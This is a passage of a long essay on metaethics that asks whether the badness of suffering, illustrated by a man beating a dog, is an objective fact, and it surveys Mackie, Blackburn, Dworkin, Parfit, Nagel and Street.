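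The American philosopher Richard Rorty went further in "Human Rights, Rationality, and Sentimentality" (1993), and recommended that people stop looking for foundations. Writing during the war in Bosnia, he said that Serb soldiers who murdered and raped Muslims did not think they were violating human rights, because they did not regard their victims as fully human. He thought that telling them all rational beings have dignity would do no good. In his view, people become less cruel when they feel safe and hear sad stories that lead them to imagine themselves in a despised person's place.

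Rorty was probably right that novels and journalism have changed more minds than treatises on moral truth. But he gave little evidence beyond a broad reading of recent history, and sad stories can also encourage cruelty. People who want a massacre usually have stories about wrongs committed by the victims' grandfathers. Rorty could disapprove of those stories, as Stevenson could disapprove of false rumours, but he could not say that a rational person would be unpersuaded by them.

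### Would moral facts protect the victims?

Rorty knew people would dislike that his proposal leaves the weak waiting for the strong to feel sorry for them, because they would like the weak to have something more powerful on their side. A realist might object more generally that, without objective moral facts, victims are protected only as long as other people happen to care.

If this is a complaint about physical protection, it applies to realism as well, because moral facts cannot physically stop anyone from beating a dog. If everyone on the street stopped caring about dogs, the dog would suffer just as much in a world with objective moral facts as in a world without them. The facts would protect the dog only if someone believed in them, got them right and was moved by them. Aristotle's belief in such facts did not protect slaves, because he thought it was a fact of nature that some people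 are fit only to be slaves.

The realist may instead mean that an act should remain wrong even if people stop caring. This is a serious objection to Gauthier, for whom an animal that nobody will bargain for has no claim on anyone. It also counts against a relativist who judges the street by its own standards. But Korsgaard would say that the indifferent man is still committed to respecting the dog, and an expressivist can condemn such a street even if he imagines living there. There is still a real difference, though it is hard to see how it would help the dog, because only the realist can say that the whole street has overlooked a fact that does not depend on anyone's standpoint.

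Gauthier's exclusions also result more from his decision to use no moral premise than from anti-realism. Anyone who adds the premise that suffering is bad can include the stray dog, whether or not she believes the premise states an objective fact.

Belief in moral facts might still help victims indirectly. In a village of dog-haters, a lone objector may hold out longer if she thinks her neighbors are mistaken than if she thinks they only feel differently. But the same belief might equally give the villagers courage, and none of these philosophers had evidence about which happens more often.

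### Peter Singer's change of mind

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer is one of the few people who have argued for the moral status of animals from both sides of the dispute over moral realism. He studied at Oxford under Hare, who held that moral judgements prescribe conduct and that anyone who makes one must be willing to apply it to every similar case, including those in which they are the victim. Someone who says it is all right to beat a dog must therefore accept that it would be all right to beat them if they were in the dog's place, feeling what it feels. Most people can't sincerely accept this. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), Singer used the same requirement to argue that equal interests deserve equal consideration, whatever species they belong to. His argument did not require moral facts, but he admitted that a person could decline to make moral judgements at all without being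 irrational.

By 2014 Peter Singer had come to think that there are objective moral truths. In *The Point of View of the Universe*, he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defended Sidgwick's axiom that one individual's good matters no more than another's. They considered the objection that evolution gave us our moral beliefs because they helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were true. They argued that this may discredit favouritism towards oneself and one's family, but not a principle of equal concern for strangers, which would have been a handicap. They concluded that reason discovers the principle. They also used this argument against Sidgwick's worry that it is equally rational to put one's own happiness first. An anti-realist can reply that people may have arrived at impartiality by extending their evolved sympathies and disliking inconsistency, without perceiving any truth.

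Singer could now tell the man with the stick that he was ignoring a reason, even if the man refused to make moral judgements. But Singer still condemned factory farming and urged people in rich countries to give much more to the poor. He also moved from judging acts by how far they satisfy preferences to judging them by how much happiness and suffering they cause. This can affect the explanation of why killing is wrong, but a realist could accept either version of his moral theory.

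Singer held his conclusions for many years without believing in objective moral facts. His career is only slight evidence about other philosophers, and after defending those conclusions in public for decades, he had habit and reputation as reasons to keep them when he changed their foundation. But a reader who is persuaded that a pig's pain matters as much as a similar human pain has the same reason to stop eating bacon whichever of his books she reads.

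## Whether denying objective values changes everyday moral judgement (1965–2014)

Peter Singer condemned factory farming both before and after he came to believe in objective moral facts. This fits the view of J. L. Mackie, an Australian philosopher at Oxford, that first-order judgements such as "beating dogs is wrong" need not change when someone denies objective values. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) opens with the sentence "There are no objective values", yet much of the book argues for moral views of his own. He thought the opening sentence belonged to second-order ethics, his name for metaethics. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books also wrote that Mackie was rejecting a view about moral values, not the practice of morality.

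### Mackie's two arguments

One of Mackie's arguments starts from moral disagreement. Some societies approve of monogamy and others don't. If there were an objective fact about it, some societies must be perceiving it very badly. Mackie thought it more likely that moral codes reflect ways of life. In a passage reproduced by MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), he says people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round.

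A realist can reply that people everywhere share some general principles and apply them to different circumstances. Mackie thought this reply only partly effective, as Mizzoni notes in *Moral Realism, Objective Values And J.L. Mackie*. Monogamy is also a convenient example for Mackie. People disagree a good deal about whose suffering matters and what justifies it, but few think that suffering is good in itself. This agreement weakens the argument from disagreement in the case of suffering, though it doesn't show that suffering is objectively bad, since all humans dislike pain for biological reasons.

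The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought the argument failed altogether. In *Objectivity and Truth* (1996), he imagines millions of people who say they have seen unicorns but disagree wildly about their size and shape. We would doubt them, because real unicorns would have caused more uniform reports. But hardly anyone thinks moral facts cause moral beliefs in this way. Philosophers disagree even more than moralists do, and they don't conclude that no philosophical claim is true. Mackie couldn't consistently conclude that either, because "there are no objective values" is itself a philosophical claim. Still, if moral facts don't cause moral beliefs, the realist needs another explanation of how people come to have true ones.

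Mackie's better-known argument is that objective values would be too strange to believe in. Someone who wants to die can know that a liquid is poisonous and not mind, but anyone who knew about an objective value would have to pursue it, whatever else they wanted. Mackie's model was Plato's Form of the Good, an eternal reality outside every mind. Plato thought philosopher-kings could safely hold unlimited power because knowing this Form would be enough to make them pursue the good. Mackie objected that nothing else in the universe works like that, and that people would need "some special faculty of moral perception or intuition" to detect such values (quoted in a Harvard lecture handout, 2018).

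Christine Korsgaard answered that the world is full of things that can tell us what to do and make us do it, namely people and other animals. When a man beats a dog with a stick, its yelps have this effect on the neighbours but not on him, and an objective value was supposed to bind him too.

Mackie sometimes put the point in terms of reasons instead of motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism, he held that objective prescriptions would give people reasons that do not depend on their desires or purposes. This version avoids the problem of exhausted or depressed people, who may have a reason to act without feeling moved by it. But a critic can then reply that Mackie needs such reasons too. If the man can see and hear that the dog is in pain, he has a reason to believe it, however much he would prefer not to. So if such reasons are too strange to exist,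 there are no reasons to believe anything, including Mackie's theory.

Some error theorists respond by making an exception for reasons for belief, because they think denying them would be self-defeating. *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2023) compares them to Alice, who rejects ghosts and ghouls because she thinks nothing spooky exists. Science then convinces her that ghosts exist, but she still rejects ghouls because they are spooky. Just as Alice needs a new objection to ghouls, these error theorists need a new objection to moral reasons. The philosopher Jonas Olson has a more promising answer, that reasons for belief come from the function of belief. On this view, a belief held without regard to the evidence is defective in the way a blunt knife is, and there is nothing strange about that kind of defect. But someone who has no interest in cutting can ignore the bluntness,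 so Olson has to accept that no one has a deeper reason to follow the evidence.

### Whether suffering is still bad

If moral talk commits people to objective values and there are no such values, as Mackie held, then a neighbour who calls a dog's suffering bad is saying something untrue. So is someone who says it is wrong to torture babies merely for fun, which is roughly the example in *Ethics Without Errors*.

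This makes it hard to see how first-order judgements could survive unchanged. Someone who concludes that there are no witches can't consistently believe that the woman next door is one, though he may still dislike her. Mackie can likewise go on hating cruelty and trying to stop it, but he can't consistently believe that cruelty is wrong, in the sense he thinks the word has.

Mackie could use "bad" in another sense, and some readers think he did. Kalf (2018), in *Mackie's Conceptual Reform Moral Error Theory*, reads him as proposing to reform moral concepts. Selim Berker goes further in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, arguing that Mackie was not a moral nihilist of any kind. On either reading, Mackie can sincerely call suffering bad, but in a weaker sense than the one he thought most people use. David Lewis's loose way of speaking about values has the same result. The realist and a Mackie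 who used "bad" in this weaker sense could agree about the dog for years before noticing that they meant different things by the word.

### Abolishing moral talk, pretending, or believing anyway

Error theorists who don't redefine moral words have to decide what to do with moral language, which they think is always mistaken. Philosophers call this the "Now What" problem.

Moral abolitionists would mostly stop using moral language. Richard Garner, an American philosopher, recommended replacing moral judgement with compassion, accurate information and plain statements of what people want. Joel Marks, who had defended Kant's ethics for years, wrote in the *New York Times* in 2011 that he used to call animal agriculture wrong and would now say only that he disliked it and wanted it to stop.

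Abolitionists also hope that people will quarrel less. Greene (2002), who doesn't defend quite this form of abolition, argues that realist moral language promotes misunderstanding and makes conflicts worse, so people should change how they talk. Prospect's *Ethics is invented not encountered* suggests that some scepticism about the objectivity of our values could help opponents stop clashing, and quotes Mackie's advice that each side should try to see some force in the other's values. This is good advice, but a realist who remembers that she may be wrong can take it too. People who merely want different things also fight. If the neighbours say "we want you to stop", the man can answer that he wants to go on. If they call the beating wrong, they at least ask him for a defence that other people could accept.

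The philosopher Richard Joyce proposed in *The Myth of Morality* (2001) that error theorists might keep moral talk as a useful fiction. A man who wants to get fit may tell himself he must do fifty sit-ups, although he knows forty-nine would be enough, because once he starts making exceptions he will soon give up. Thinking "stealing is simply forbidden" could protect him from temptation in the same way, and better than working out his long-term interests each time. He would still deny believing it if asked in a serious discussion.

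A moral fiction may stop influencing people when they most need it to. Filmgoers cry over characters but would not give up their savings for them. Hume's sensible knave, holding his dead friend's money, has a strong incentive to remember that morality is only a story. Joyce can reply that habits of thought learned in childhood are harder to set aside than a film. If so, it is doubtful that the person is still pretending.

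In *Moral Error Theory* (2014), Olson advises people to keep believing moral claims in daily life and to remember, when doing philosophy, that those claims are untrue. People can certainly live like this, just as a woman who knows that lottery draws are random may still believe her number is due when she buys a ticket. Someone who followed Olson's advice would keep whatever restraint moral beliefs provide, and she would be sincere when she called a dog's suffering bad. But she would be relying on beliefs she rejects whenever she examines them. Everyday belief and philosophical disbelief are also hard to keep apart when writing philosophy about how people should treat animals.

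### Blackburn and the street of dog-haters

Simon Blackburn agrees with Mackie that people project their attitudes onto the world, but he doesn't think this makes everyday moral judgement mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectivism and quasi-realism* illustrates projection with Jane, who sees two youths hurting a cat, hears the howls and feels disapproval. She then judges the act impermissible as if she had noticed one more feature of it. Mackie would say that Jane has made a mistake, but Blackburn thinks she is using moral language for its proper purpose, to express attitudes and put them up for discussion. With his quasi-realism, he tries to show that she is also entitled to speak of moral truth, moral facts and moral mistakes.

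The hardest test is a sentence like "beating dogs would be wrong even if we all approved of it", because it sounds like something only a realist could say. Blackburn reads it as a first-order claim about an imagined case. When the neighbour imagines a street full of people who enjoy watching the beatings, she judges them by the attitudes she has now, not those she would have if she were one of them. The imagined dog is in just as much pain, and she condemns the beating. Her sentence expresses an opposition to beating dogs that does not depend on anyone's approval, including her own. An expressivist can share this opposition, so he can sincerely say the same sentence.

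Blackburn treats "beating dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" as a moral opinion too, and he rejects it as repugnant. An emotivist could reject Russell's remark about wanton cruelty in the same way.

Many critics reply that Blackburn must still say what wrongness itself depends on, and that he is bound to answer "our attitudes". Berker (2020), in *Quasi-Dependence*, objects to an earlier step, where Blackburn takes "kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" to mean "if we didn't disapprove of it, it wouldn't be wrong". Berker argues that "because" means more than "if". Suppose an act is required exactly when it produces the most happiness. Then if a particular act weren't required, it wouldn't produce the most happiness. Yet nobody would say that it produces the most happiness because it is required. So Blackburn hasn't explained what moral "because" sentences mean, and the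 neighbour needs one to say that the beating is wrong because it hurts. Berker suggests a repair based on the "because" in "she dislikes him because he lies", though he sees a problem with that too.

### The Frege-Geach problem

Suppose the realist neighbour discovers that the subjectivist's cousin, an expressivist, has been paying someone to stage dog fights. She might argue with him as follows:

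1. If causing suffering is wrong, then paying others to cause it is wrong.
2. Causing suffering is wrong.
3. So paying others to cause it is wrong.

In 1965, the British philosopher Peter Geach used an argument of this form about tormenting a cat and getting one's little brother to do it. He credited the German logician Gottlob Frege with the point that a sentence can have the same meaning whether or not the speaker asserts it.

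The argument is obviously valid, but emotivists such as Ayer have trouble explaining why. For them, the second premise expresses disapproval of causing suffering, but the same words express no disapproval in the if-clause of the first premise. If the words mean different things in the two premises, the argument fails in the same way as "if he is at the bank, his feet are wet; he is at the bank, cashing a cheque; so his feet are wet", where "bank" means first a riverbank and then a financial institution. Philosophers also usually define a valid argument as one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are, and emotivists hold that expressions of disapproval are neither true nor false.

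In 1984 Blackburn answered that the first premise expresses an attitude towards a combination of attitudes. Let D(*x*) stand for disapproving of *x*. The expressivist's version of the argument is then roughly:

1. D(disapproving of causing suffering without disapproving of paying for it)
2. D(causing suffering)
3. So D(paying for it)

If the cousin accepts both premises but doesn't disapprove of paying, he has a combination of attitudes that he himself disapproves of, which Blackburn calls a fractured sensibility.

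Crispin Wright and others objected that Blackburn had found a moral failing where he needed a logical one, and this seems right. Someone who accepts the first two steps of the neighbour's argument but denies the third contradicts himself, whereas a hypocrite who hates hypocrisy only falls short of his own standards.

Blackburn's later account, from 1988, looks more like logic. Anyone who accepts the first premise commits himself to a choice, either to tolerate causing suffering or to disapprove of paying for it. The second premise rules out tolerating it, so only disapproval of paying remains. But this works only if tolerating something is inconsistent with disapproving of it, in the strict sense in which "it is raining" is inconsistent with "it isn't". The word "not" shows why that is hard to establish. There are three places for it in "she thinks causing suffering is wrong":

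- She does not think causing suffering is wrong.
- She thinks causing suffering is not wrong.
- She thinks not causing suffering is wrong.

"She disapproves of causing suffering" has only two places for a "not". She may not disapprove of causing it, or she may disapprove of not causing it. Neither means that she thinks causing it is permissible. Blackburn can add toleration as a separate attitude to fill the gap, but he then has to explain why disapproval and toleration of the same thing contradict each other. Contradiction between beliefs is easy to explain, because one person believes the negation of what the other believes. Expressivists have offered several explanations of how attitudes can contradict each other, but none has won general acceptance.

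Expressivists also have a quicker way to explain how moral sentences can appear after "if". If calling a moral sentence true only repeats it, expressivists can call moral sentences true, and presumably any sentence that can be true can be used this way. Blackburn uses this argument as well as the slower work on logic. *Minimalism and quasi-realism* objects that if this modest idea of truth is enough to solve the problem, we can drop the projection of attitudes as an unnecessary complication. Blackburn would then need other grounds for his theory, such as the connection between moral judgement and motivation.

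Expressivists still reason from moral premises as everyone else does, and the cousin would look foolish if he said he accepted both premises but his theory of language exempted him from the conclusion. The problem gives the realist a reason to doubt his account of what he is doing when he argues, but not to stop arguing with him.

### Dworkin on "objectively wrong"

Mackie and Blackburn both wanted to say something about morality that was not itself a moral claim. Dworkin thought this was impossible. He imagines a speaker who says that abortion is wrong, then adds that he isn't just venting his emotions, that it would be wrong even if nobody thought so, and that it is really and objectively wrong. Philosophers like Mackie think the additions belong to metaphysics and try to deny them without challenging the first remark. Dworkin replies that the additions are moral claims too. The speaker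 may admit that calling soccer a bad game only expresses his taste, but when he calls abortion objectively wrong, he means that its wrongness doesn't depend on anyone's tastes or reactions. Dworkin concludes that anyone who denies this is taking a moral position and needs moral reasons for it.

Dworkin looked for a way to interpret the additions as something other than moral claims, but found only absurd interpretations. For example, the speaker might mean that special particles, which Dworkin called "morons", carry moral properties to the human brain. Everyone can agree that these particles don't exist, but no one's belief that abortion is wrong depends on them.

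This works well against subjectivists. Suppose the wickedness of genocide consists in the outrage that most people feel about it. Then genocide would stop being wicked if people stopped feeling outraged. A subjectivist can tie its wickedness to people's reactions today, but Dworkin thought the subjectivist would still have to say that genocide would not have been wicked if human reactions had evolved differently. These are moral claims, and most people would reject them. So subjectivism can change someone's first-order judgements, at least about imaginary cases, though the subjectivist and realist neighbours can still agree about every dog they are likely to meet. David Enoch, in *How Objectivity Matters* (2010), also denies that metaethics is morally neutral.

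Otsuka (1996), commenting on the article, gave the example of Victorians who think that eating sea urchins is objectively disgusting and that eating with one's fingers is objectively gauche. We might share their distaste and still think they are wrong to consider it objective, which suggests that one can deny that a judgement is objective without giving it up. Dworkin (1997) answered that the Victorians' mistake is itself aesthetic, since they hold food to standards that suit fine art. That may be right about sea urchins, but it doesn't show that every mistake about objectivity is of this kind.

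Dworkin's argument is weaker against error theorists. He says that someone who denies that there are any moral properties has the same practical message as someone who thinks abortion permissible, because both reject moral grounds for demanding or opposing it. But the person who thinks it permissible also thinks it would be wrong to interfere, and the error theorist doesn't. And it doesn't seem to be a religious claim to say that there are no gods. Dworkin answers that religion and astrology make claims about what causes what, so outside evidence can count against them, while morality makes no such claims. But Mackie also objected to demands that bind people whatever they want. Dworkin finds nothing strange in such demands, because it is part of the meaning of "duty" that a duty gives one a reason. A believer could equally say that it is part of the meaning of "God" that we must obey him,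 but this wouldn't persuade an atheist.

Dworkin's sharpest criticism was of Blackburn. He argued that if Blackburn accepts "cruelty would be wrong whatever anyone felt" as a moral claim, and "its wrongness is an independent fact" only says the same thing more pompously, Blackburn must accept that too. This leaves him with nothing to deny, and so with no distinct theory. Blackburn (1996) replied that he had been reading such claims as moral ones since 1980, and that Dworkin was repeating him. He said he aimed to explain moral judgement, not to find a realist to contradict. Dworkin answered that if an explanation leaves all our beliefs about moral facts exactly as they were, it also leaves us with our old puzzles about them, such as how a belief about an independent fact could move anyone to act.

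James Dreier has suggested that realists and quasi-realists who accept all the same moral sentences might still differ in how they explain what it is to think that something is wrong, according to a review of *Passions and Projections* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Realists refer to wrongness in their explanation, whereas quasi-realists refer only to such things as attitudes and their role in guiding action. If this is the only difference, it will affect their theories of moral thought but not what either of them says about the dog.

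### Sturgeon's question

Nicholas Sturgeon, an American moral realist, asked in the title of a 1986 paper what difference it makes whether moral realism is true. Quasi-realists had made the question pressing by promising people nearly everything that realism offered. *The Many Moral Realisms* (2014) quotes a 1980 warning that rejecting realism can be the start of a life that is "empty, brutish, and long". It also cites a suggestion by the sociologist Robert Bellah and his colleagues that people may need to accept realism to enjoy the psychological benefits of commitment. Hare's student from Lausanne fits the warning, at least for a week, but Bertrand Russell doubted objective values for half a century and remained committed to one cause after another.

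Hare had asked people to imagine two worlds, one with objective values and one in which those values have been annihilated. People in both worlds go on caring about the same things, and he could see no difference between the worlds. Mackie saw two differences. Where there are objective values, something validates people's concerns, and a person can acquire a new concern just by finding something out, whereas in the other world he has to develop a new feeling. So a realist can say that the man with the stick is ignorant of something, while Mackie can say only that he lacks a feeling that the neighbours have. Either way, the neighbours would probably begin by trying to make him notice the dog's pain.

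The difference also depends on the kind of realism. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, argues that reductive realists, who identify moral properties with natural ones, can make the same moves as expressivists, and that the remaining difference between the two views is unimportant. Realists who think moral facts are unlike any natural fact would not accept this, because they think expressivists leave those facts out.

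Most of these positions allow people to assert "suffering is bad" sincerely:

| Position | Can someone who holds it sincerely assert "suffering is bad"? |
|---|---|
| Moral realism | Yes, as an objective fact |
| Constructivism | Yes, if it follows from the standpoint of an agent who values or reasons |
| Subjectivism and relativism | Yes, if the relevant attitudes or standards count against suffering |
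| Expressivism | Yes, as the expression of an attitude, which they may also call true |
| Error theory, abolitionist | No, but they can say that they hate suffering |
| Error theory, fictionalist | No, they can say the words but are only pretending to assert them |
| Error theory, Olson's version | Yes in daily life, but they take it back when doing philosophy |

A realist may complain that subjectivists and expressivists don't mean what she means when they call the dog's suffering bad. This disagreement is about what makes the claim true, or what it expresses, and doesn't make them insincere. Error theorists who keep the ordinary meaning of "bad" are in a more awkward position. If the man beating the dog asks whether its suffering is really bad, an honest error theorist has to say no, and should immediately add that the beating hurts the dog and that he won't let it continue.

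## Whether the badness of pain is an objective fact (1984–2026)

An error theorist has to say that a person's own toothache isn't really bad, which the person would find hard to believe. People can sincerely doubt that promises bind them or that equality matters, but few people with a toothache doubt that something bad is happening. This is why realists so often turn to pain. The American philosopher Sharon Street argues against realism in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), but she calls physical pain one of the strongest temptations towards it.

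"Pain is bad" can mean at least three things: that I have a reason to end my own pain, that pain is bad for whoever suffers it, or that pain is bad from every standpoint, so that everybody has a reason to prevent it. On the second meaning, beating a dog is bad for the dog whatever the man beating it thinks. But an egoist could agree with that and still see no reason to stop. If the neighbours want to tell the man that he has a reason to stop even if he doesn't care about dogs, they need the third claim, and most arguments about pain start from a weaker one.

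### From my pain to anyone's pain

Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher, tried to get from my pain to everyone's in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When I am in severe pain, I take myself to have a reason to end it.
2. I still think so when I look at myself from the outside, as one person among many.
3. What gives me this reason is how the pain feels, not the fact that it is mine.
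4. So from the outside I can see a reason for the pain to stop, whoever has it.
5. So anyone's pain gives everyone a reason to want it to stop, and to help if they can.

A subjectivist can accept the first two steps. When she looks at herself from the outside, she sees someone who hates what she is feeling, and she thinks hating a feeling gives a person a reason to end it. Critics usually reject the third step. Sidgwick's egoist, for example, thinks it matters a great deal whose pain it is.

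Nagel defended the third step by pointing out that people in agony don't need to think about themselves to want the pain gone. Someone who had lost all idea of being one person among others would want this just as badly. That is probably true, and it fits babies and dogs. But it shows only that a sufferer need not think of the pain as his own. His reason to end it could still depend on its being his.

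Nagel agreed that many of a person's reasons are not reasons for anyone else. If I want to climb Kilimanjaro, I have a reason to train, but you may have no reason to want me to reach the top. He thought pain was different because people choose their ambitions but can't help hating pain. It isn't clear why this difference should matter, since people don't choose to love their children either, and their love doesn't give strangers a reason to love those children.

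Nagel was more persuasive when he imagined two patients in a burn ward, both in terrible pain. The first hopes they will both get morphine. The second understands why the first wants some for himself, but can't see what reason he has to want it for anyone else, and wonders if his own groaning is bothering the man. Nagel thought that a patient who really believed this would have to see himself the same way. From the outside, he would have a reason to want relief, but there would be no reason why he should get any. Few people can think this about their own agony. An egoist can, though, because wanting the morphine is enough to make him call the nurse, whether or not there is a reason, from the outside, for his pain to end.

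If Nagel's argument works, objective badness is less mysterious than Mackie thought. For Nagel, the objective badness of pain is just the fact that anyone who can look at the world objectively has a reason to want the pain to stop, not an extra property of the pain. Mackie would still have found it strange that such a reason applies to people regardless of what they want.

### The man who doesn't mind Tuesdays

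The British philosopher Derek Parfit started from the more modest claim that a person has a reason to avoid their own pain. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he described a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares in advance about those that will come on a Tuesday. He would rather have an agonising operation next Tuesday than a mildly painful one on Wednesday. He knows how much the operation will hurt and that he will be the one in agony, and when Tuesday comes he will mind the pain as much as anyone.

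Parfit thought this preference irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to care less about agony. If he was right, a preference can be irrational without resting on a false belief, contrary to Hume's view.

In *On What Matters* (2011) Parfit turned a similar thought into an argument against all theories on which reasons for action come from desires. These theories concern reasons in general and not only moral ones. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, examines the argument, which comes to this:

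1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony.
2. If reasons come only from the desires people have now, or would have now after informed deliberation, then someone with no such desire to avoid future agony has no reason to avoid it.
3. So reasons do not come only from those desires.

Agony is a better example for Parfit's argument than morality would be. As Sobel notes, many subjectivists readily accept that a person who doesn't care about morality may have no reason to be moral. Harman said much the same about his hired killer. It is harder to say that someone facing a day of agony has no reason to avoid it.

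A subjectivist will want to answer that the man has a reason because he is going to hate the agony. Parfit replied that disliking a sensation differs from wanting not to have it in two ways. People can dislike only what they are feeling now, but they can want to avoid future pain. Also, the desire to be rid of a disliked sensation can be fulfilled, either because the sensation stops or because the person stops minding it, whereas a dislike cannot be fulfilled. Sobel answers that this separates dislikes from only one sort of desire, and they may still be desires of another sort. He adds that a subjectivist has good grounds to take dislikes seriously, because desires are most trustworthy when people know exactly what they want or want to avoid is like, and nobody knows a sensation better than the person having it.

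Parfit put more weight on his other reply, that a dislike the man will have on Tuesday is not a desire he has today. Sobel thinks this makes subjectivism narrower than it has to be. A subjectivist could say that if the man will have a reason on Tuesday to want the agony to stop, he already has a reason on Monday to prevent it. This is sensible, but it faces a question Parfit asked in 1984. If a reason can be mine without being yours, why can't it also be mine today without being mine tomorrow? A subjectivist who thinks reasons carry over from one day to another, but not from one person to another, has to explain the difference. She can't do so by saying that people care about their own futures, because the man doesn't care about future Tuesdays.

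So the argument from agony is a serious problem for anyone who bases reasons on present desires, but a much smaller one for those who also count future dislikes. Sobel's *Pain for Objectivists* (2005) had also challenged objectivists, arguing that neither Parfit nor Scanlon had found a plausible alternative to desires as the source of reasons of mere taste, such as a reason to choose one flavour of ice cream over another.

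### Street's reply about strange people

Street defended the man in a 2009 paper, "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference". She thought he seems irrational mostly because we haven't imagined him in enough detail. She considered two ways of filling in the story, which the philosopher Richard Chappell describes in a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

In one version, which is closer to Parfit's own, the man starts to care at midnight. On Monday he plots to ensure the operation goes ahead, and on Tuesday he tries to escape it. It is almost as if another person took over his body once a week, and what he does to that person looks more like cruelty than a failure of reason.

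In the other, the man is indifferent on Tuesdays too. Street calls him Indy, and suggests that some bizarre evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle in which he becomes detached from his pain every Tuesday, like a monk walking calmly over hot coals. Since he doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays, it makes sense for him to book his operations then. Street calls people like this, who are perfectly consistent but have very odd values, "ideally coherent eccentrics". She argues that they are so unlike us that, once we picture them properly, we should be less confident that they are irrational.

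Chappell replied that Indy differs from the man Parfit described. Indy responds to a difference in how pain feels, whereas Parfit's man was supposed to care about the day itself. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, Indy could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding his pain. Chappell therefore offered Indy a choice. A machine will give him either moderate suffering on a Wednesday or intense suffering on a Tuesday, after brainwashing him into thinking the Tuesday is a Wednesday so that he doesn't become detached from the pain. Choosing the moderate suffering would show that he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, while choosing the intense suffering would make him seem just as irrational as Parfit said.

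This is a good answer, because the suffering in Chappell's example is ordinary suffering and only the preference is strange. But it doesn't establish realism, since a subjectivist who counts future dislikes can also say the man is making a mistake.

Street's view is more disturbing when the eccentric harms someone else. Philosophers often imagine a perfectly coherent Caligula, who on full reflection wants above all to torture people. If his reasons depend on his own values, he seems to have every reason to torture them. Street can say that the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop him, but not that he has overlooked a reason of his own, just as Hume couldn't say this of the sensible knave.

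### Evolution and the coincidence

Street's own 2006 case against realism begins with natural selection. An animal that took danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would leave fewer descendants than one that valued its own survival, fed its young and returned favours. People in very different cultures tend to value these things, and chimpanzees behave as if they value some of them too. Street allows that the details of this history are speculative, but thinks the outline is secure enough to ask what follows from it.

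Suppose some truths about value hold regardless of anyone's attitudes. Then the evolutionary pressures on our values were either related to those truths or unrelated to them.

If the evolutionary forces that shaped our values had nothing to do with objective truths about value, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our values to be right. Street compares relying on those forces to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We would then have to conclude that most of our judgements about value are probably mistaken, which hardly anyone believes.

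Street thinks that a realist who accepts a connection has to say that our ancestors did better because they could detect the truth about value. She regards this as a bad scientific explanation, because the truth of their judgements adds nothing to it. Parents who felt that they had to feed their children had more surviving children, whether or not it was true that they ought to feed them.

In Street's view, anti-realists do not have this problem. Evolution, culture and other influences gave people their attitudes, and the truth about value depends on which of those attitudes people keep after testing them against one another. "Before life began, nothing was valuable", she writes, and creatures began to value things because those that did tended to survive.

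Realists could say that knowledge of value is a by-product of natural selection, which made people intelligent for other reasons, and that people then used their intelligence to work out moral truths, as they did with astrophysics. Street answers that grasping such truths would take a highly specialised ability, which is no more likely to have arisen by accident than the human eye. The realist may need only a general capacity for reasoning, but reasoning about value starts from judgements that evolution has influenced.

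It is also unclear how much our evolutionary history can tell us about metaethics. In *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, Berker (2014) grants for the sake of argument that evolution has deeply affected our judgements, but argues that, for the most part, nothing follows about what ultimately makes them true. Street's argument is mainly about how a realist could know moral truths. Even if it succeeds, a realist could still believe that there are moral facts and give up her confidence in knowing them, though few realists would be happy with that.

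Singer and de Lazari-Radek could defend impartial benevolence against evolutionary debunking by saying that it had been no use to our ancestors. Hating pain was useful, so a realist who holds that pain is objectively bad needs a different reply. The obvious one is that evolution explains why injuries hurt, but pain is bad by its nature, whatever we think of it. If so, it is no coincidence that creatures who feel pain know of something bad.

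### What follows if pain includes dislike

Street's answer depends on what the realist means by "pain". She considers only whether pain is bad for the sufferer, because she thinks if realism fails there, it will also fail for the claim that others have a reason to help.

The realist might say that pain is a type of sensation, which people happen to dislike but could have liked. After certain drugs or operations, some patients report that they still have the same sensation but it no longer bothers them. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a miracle drug and begins to enjoy the sensation. He may still have good reasons to let the leg heal, since he needs to walk. But it is hard to believe that the sensation itself gives him a reason to get rid of it, or that he is making a mistake by enjoying it. If the realist insists that he is, it is again a coincidence that our evolved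 judgments match the objective facts. Animals that enjoyed the feeling of breaking bones would have left few descendants, so we would think this sensation bad whether or not it was.

Alternatively, the realist might say that a sensation counts as pain only if the creature having it unreflectively takes it as something to avoid, reduce or stop. Street finds this plausible. On this view, a sensation is a pain only because the creature dislikes it, just as Romeo is Juliet's beloved only because she loves him. But then the badness of pain depends on the sufferer's attitude, and Street defines realism as the view that some truths about value are independent of all such attitudes. She concludes that pain may well be bad, but not in the way realists think.

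Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, objects that hardly any realist has held the view Street refutes. Nagel and Parfit are realists about pain if anyone is. Yet Nagel wrote that people feel "involuntary desire or aversion" towards physical pleasure and pain, and Parfit thought that what is bad about pain is having a sensation one dislikes, and that without the dislike nothing about it would be bad.

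Skarsaune also thinks Street conflates disliking a sensation, being moved to stop it, and believing that it is bad. Dogs can dislike their pain without any concept of badness. So pain can depend on dislike without its badness depending on anyone's opinion. On his account, a realist about pain holds that, with a few possible exceptions, someone who is in pain and judges "this pain isn't bad" is mistaken.

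A dog's hatred of its own pain does not seem to make the badness of that pain subjective. Whether a man is lonely depends on his feelings, but there is still a fact about it, which his friends can get wrong. Similarly, the dog's hatred is part of what is happening to the dog. A realist treats that hatred as part of the evidence that the dog's experience is bad, and thinks the experience would still be bad if everyone judged otherwise.

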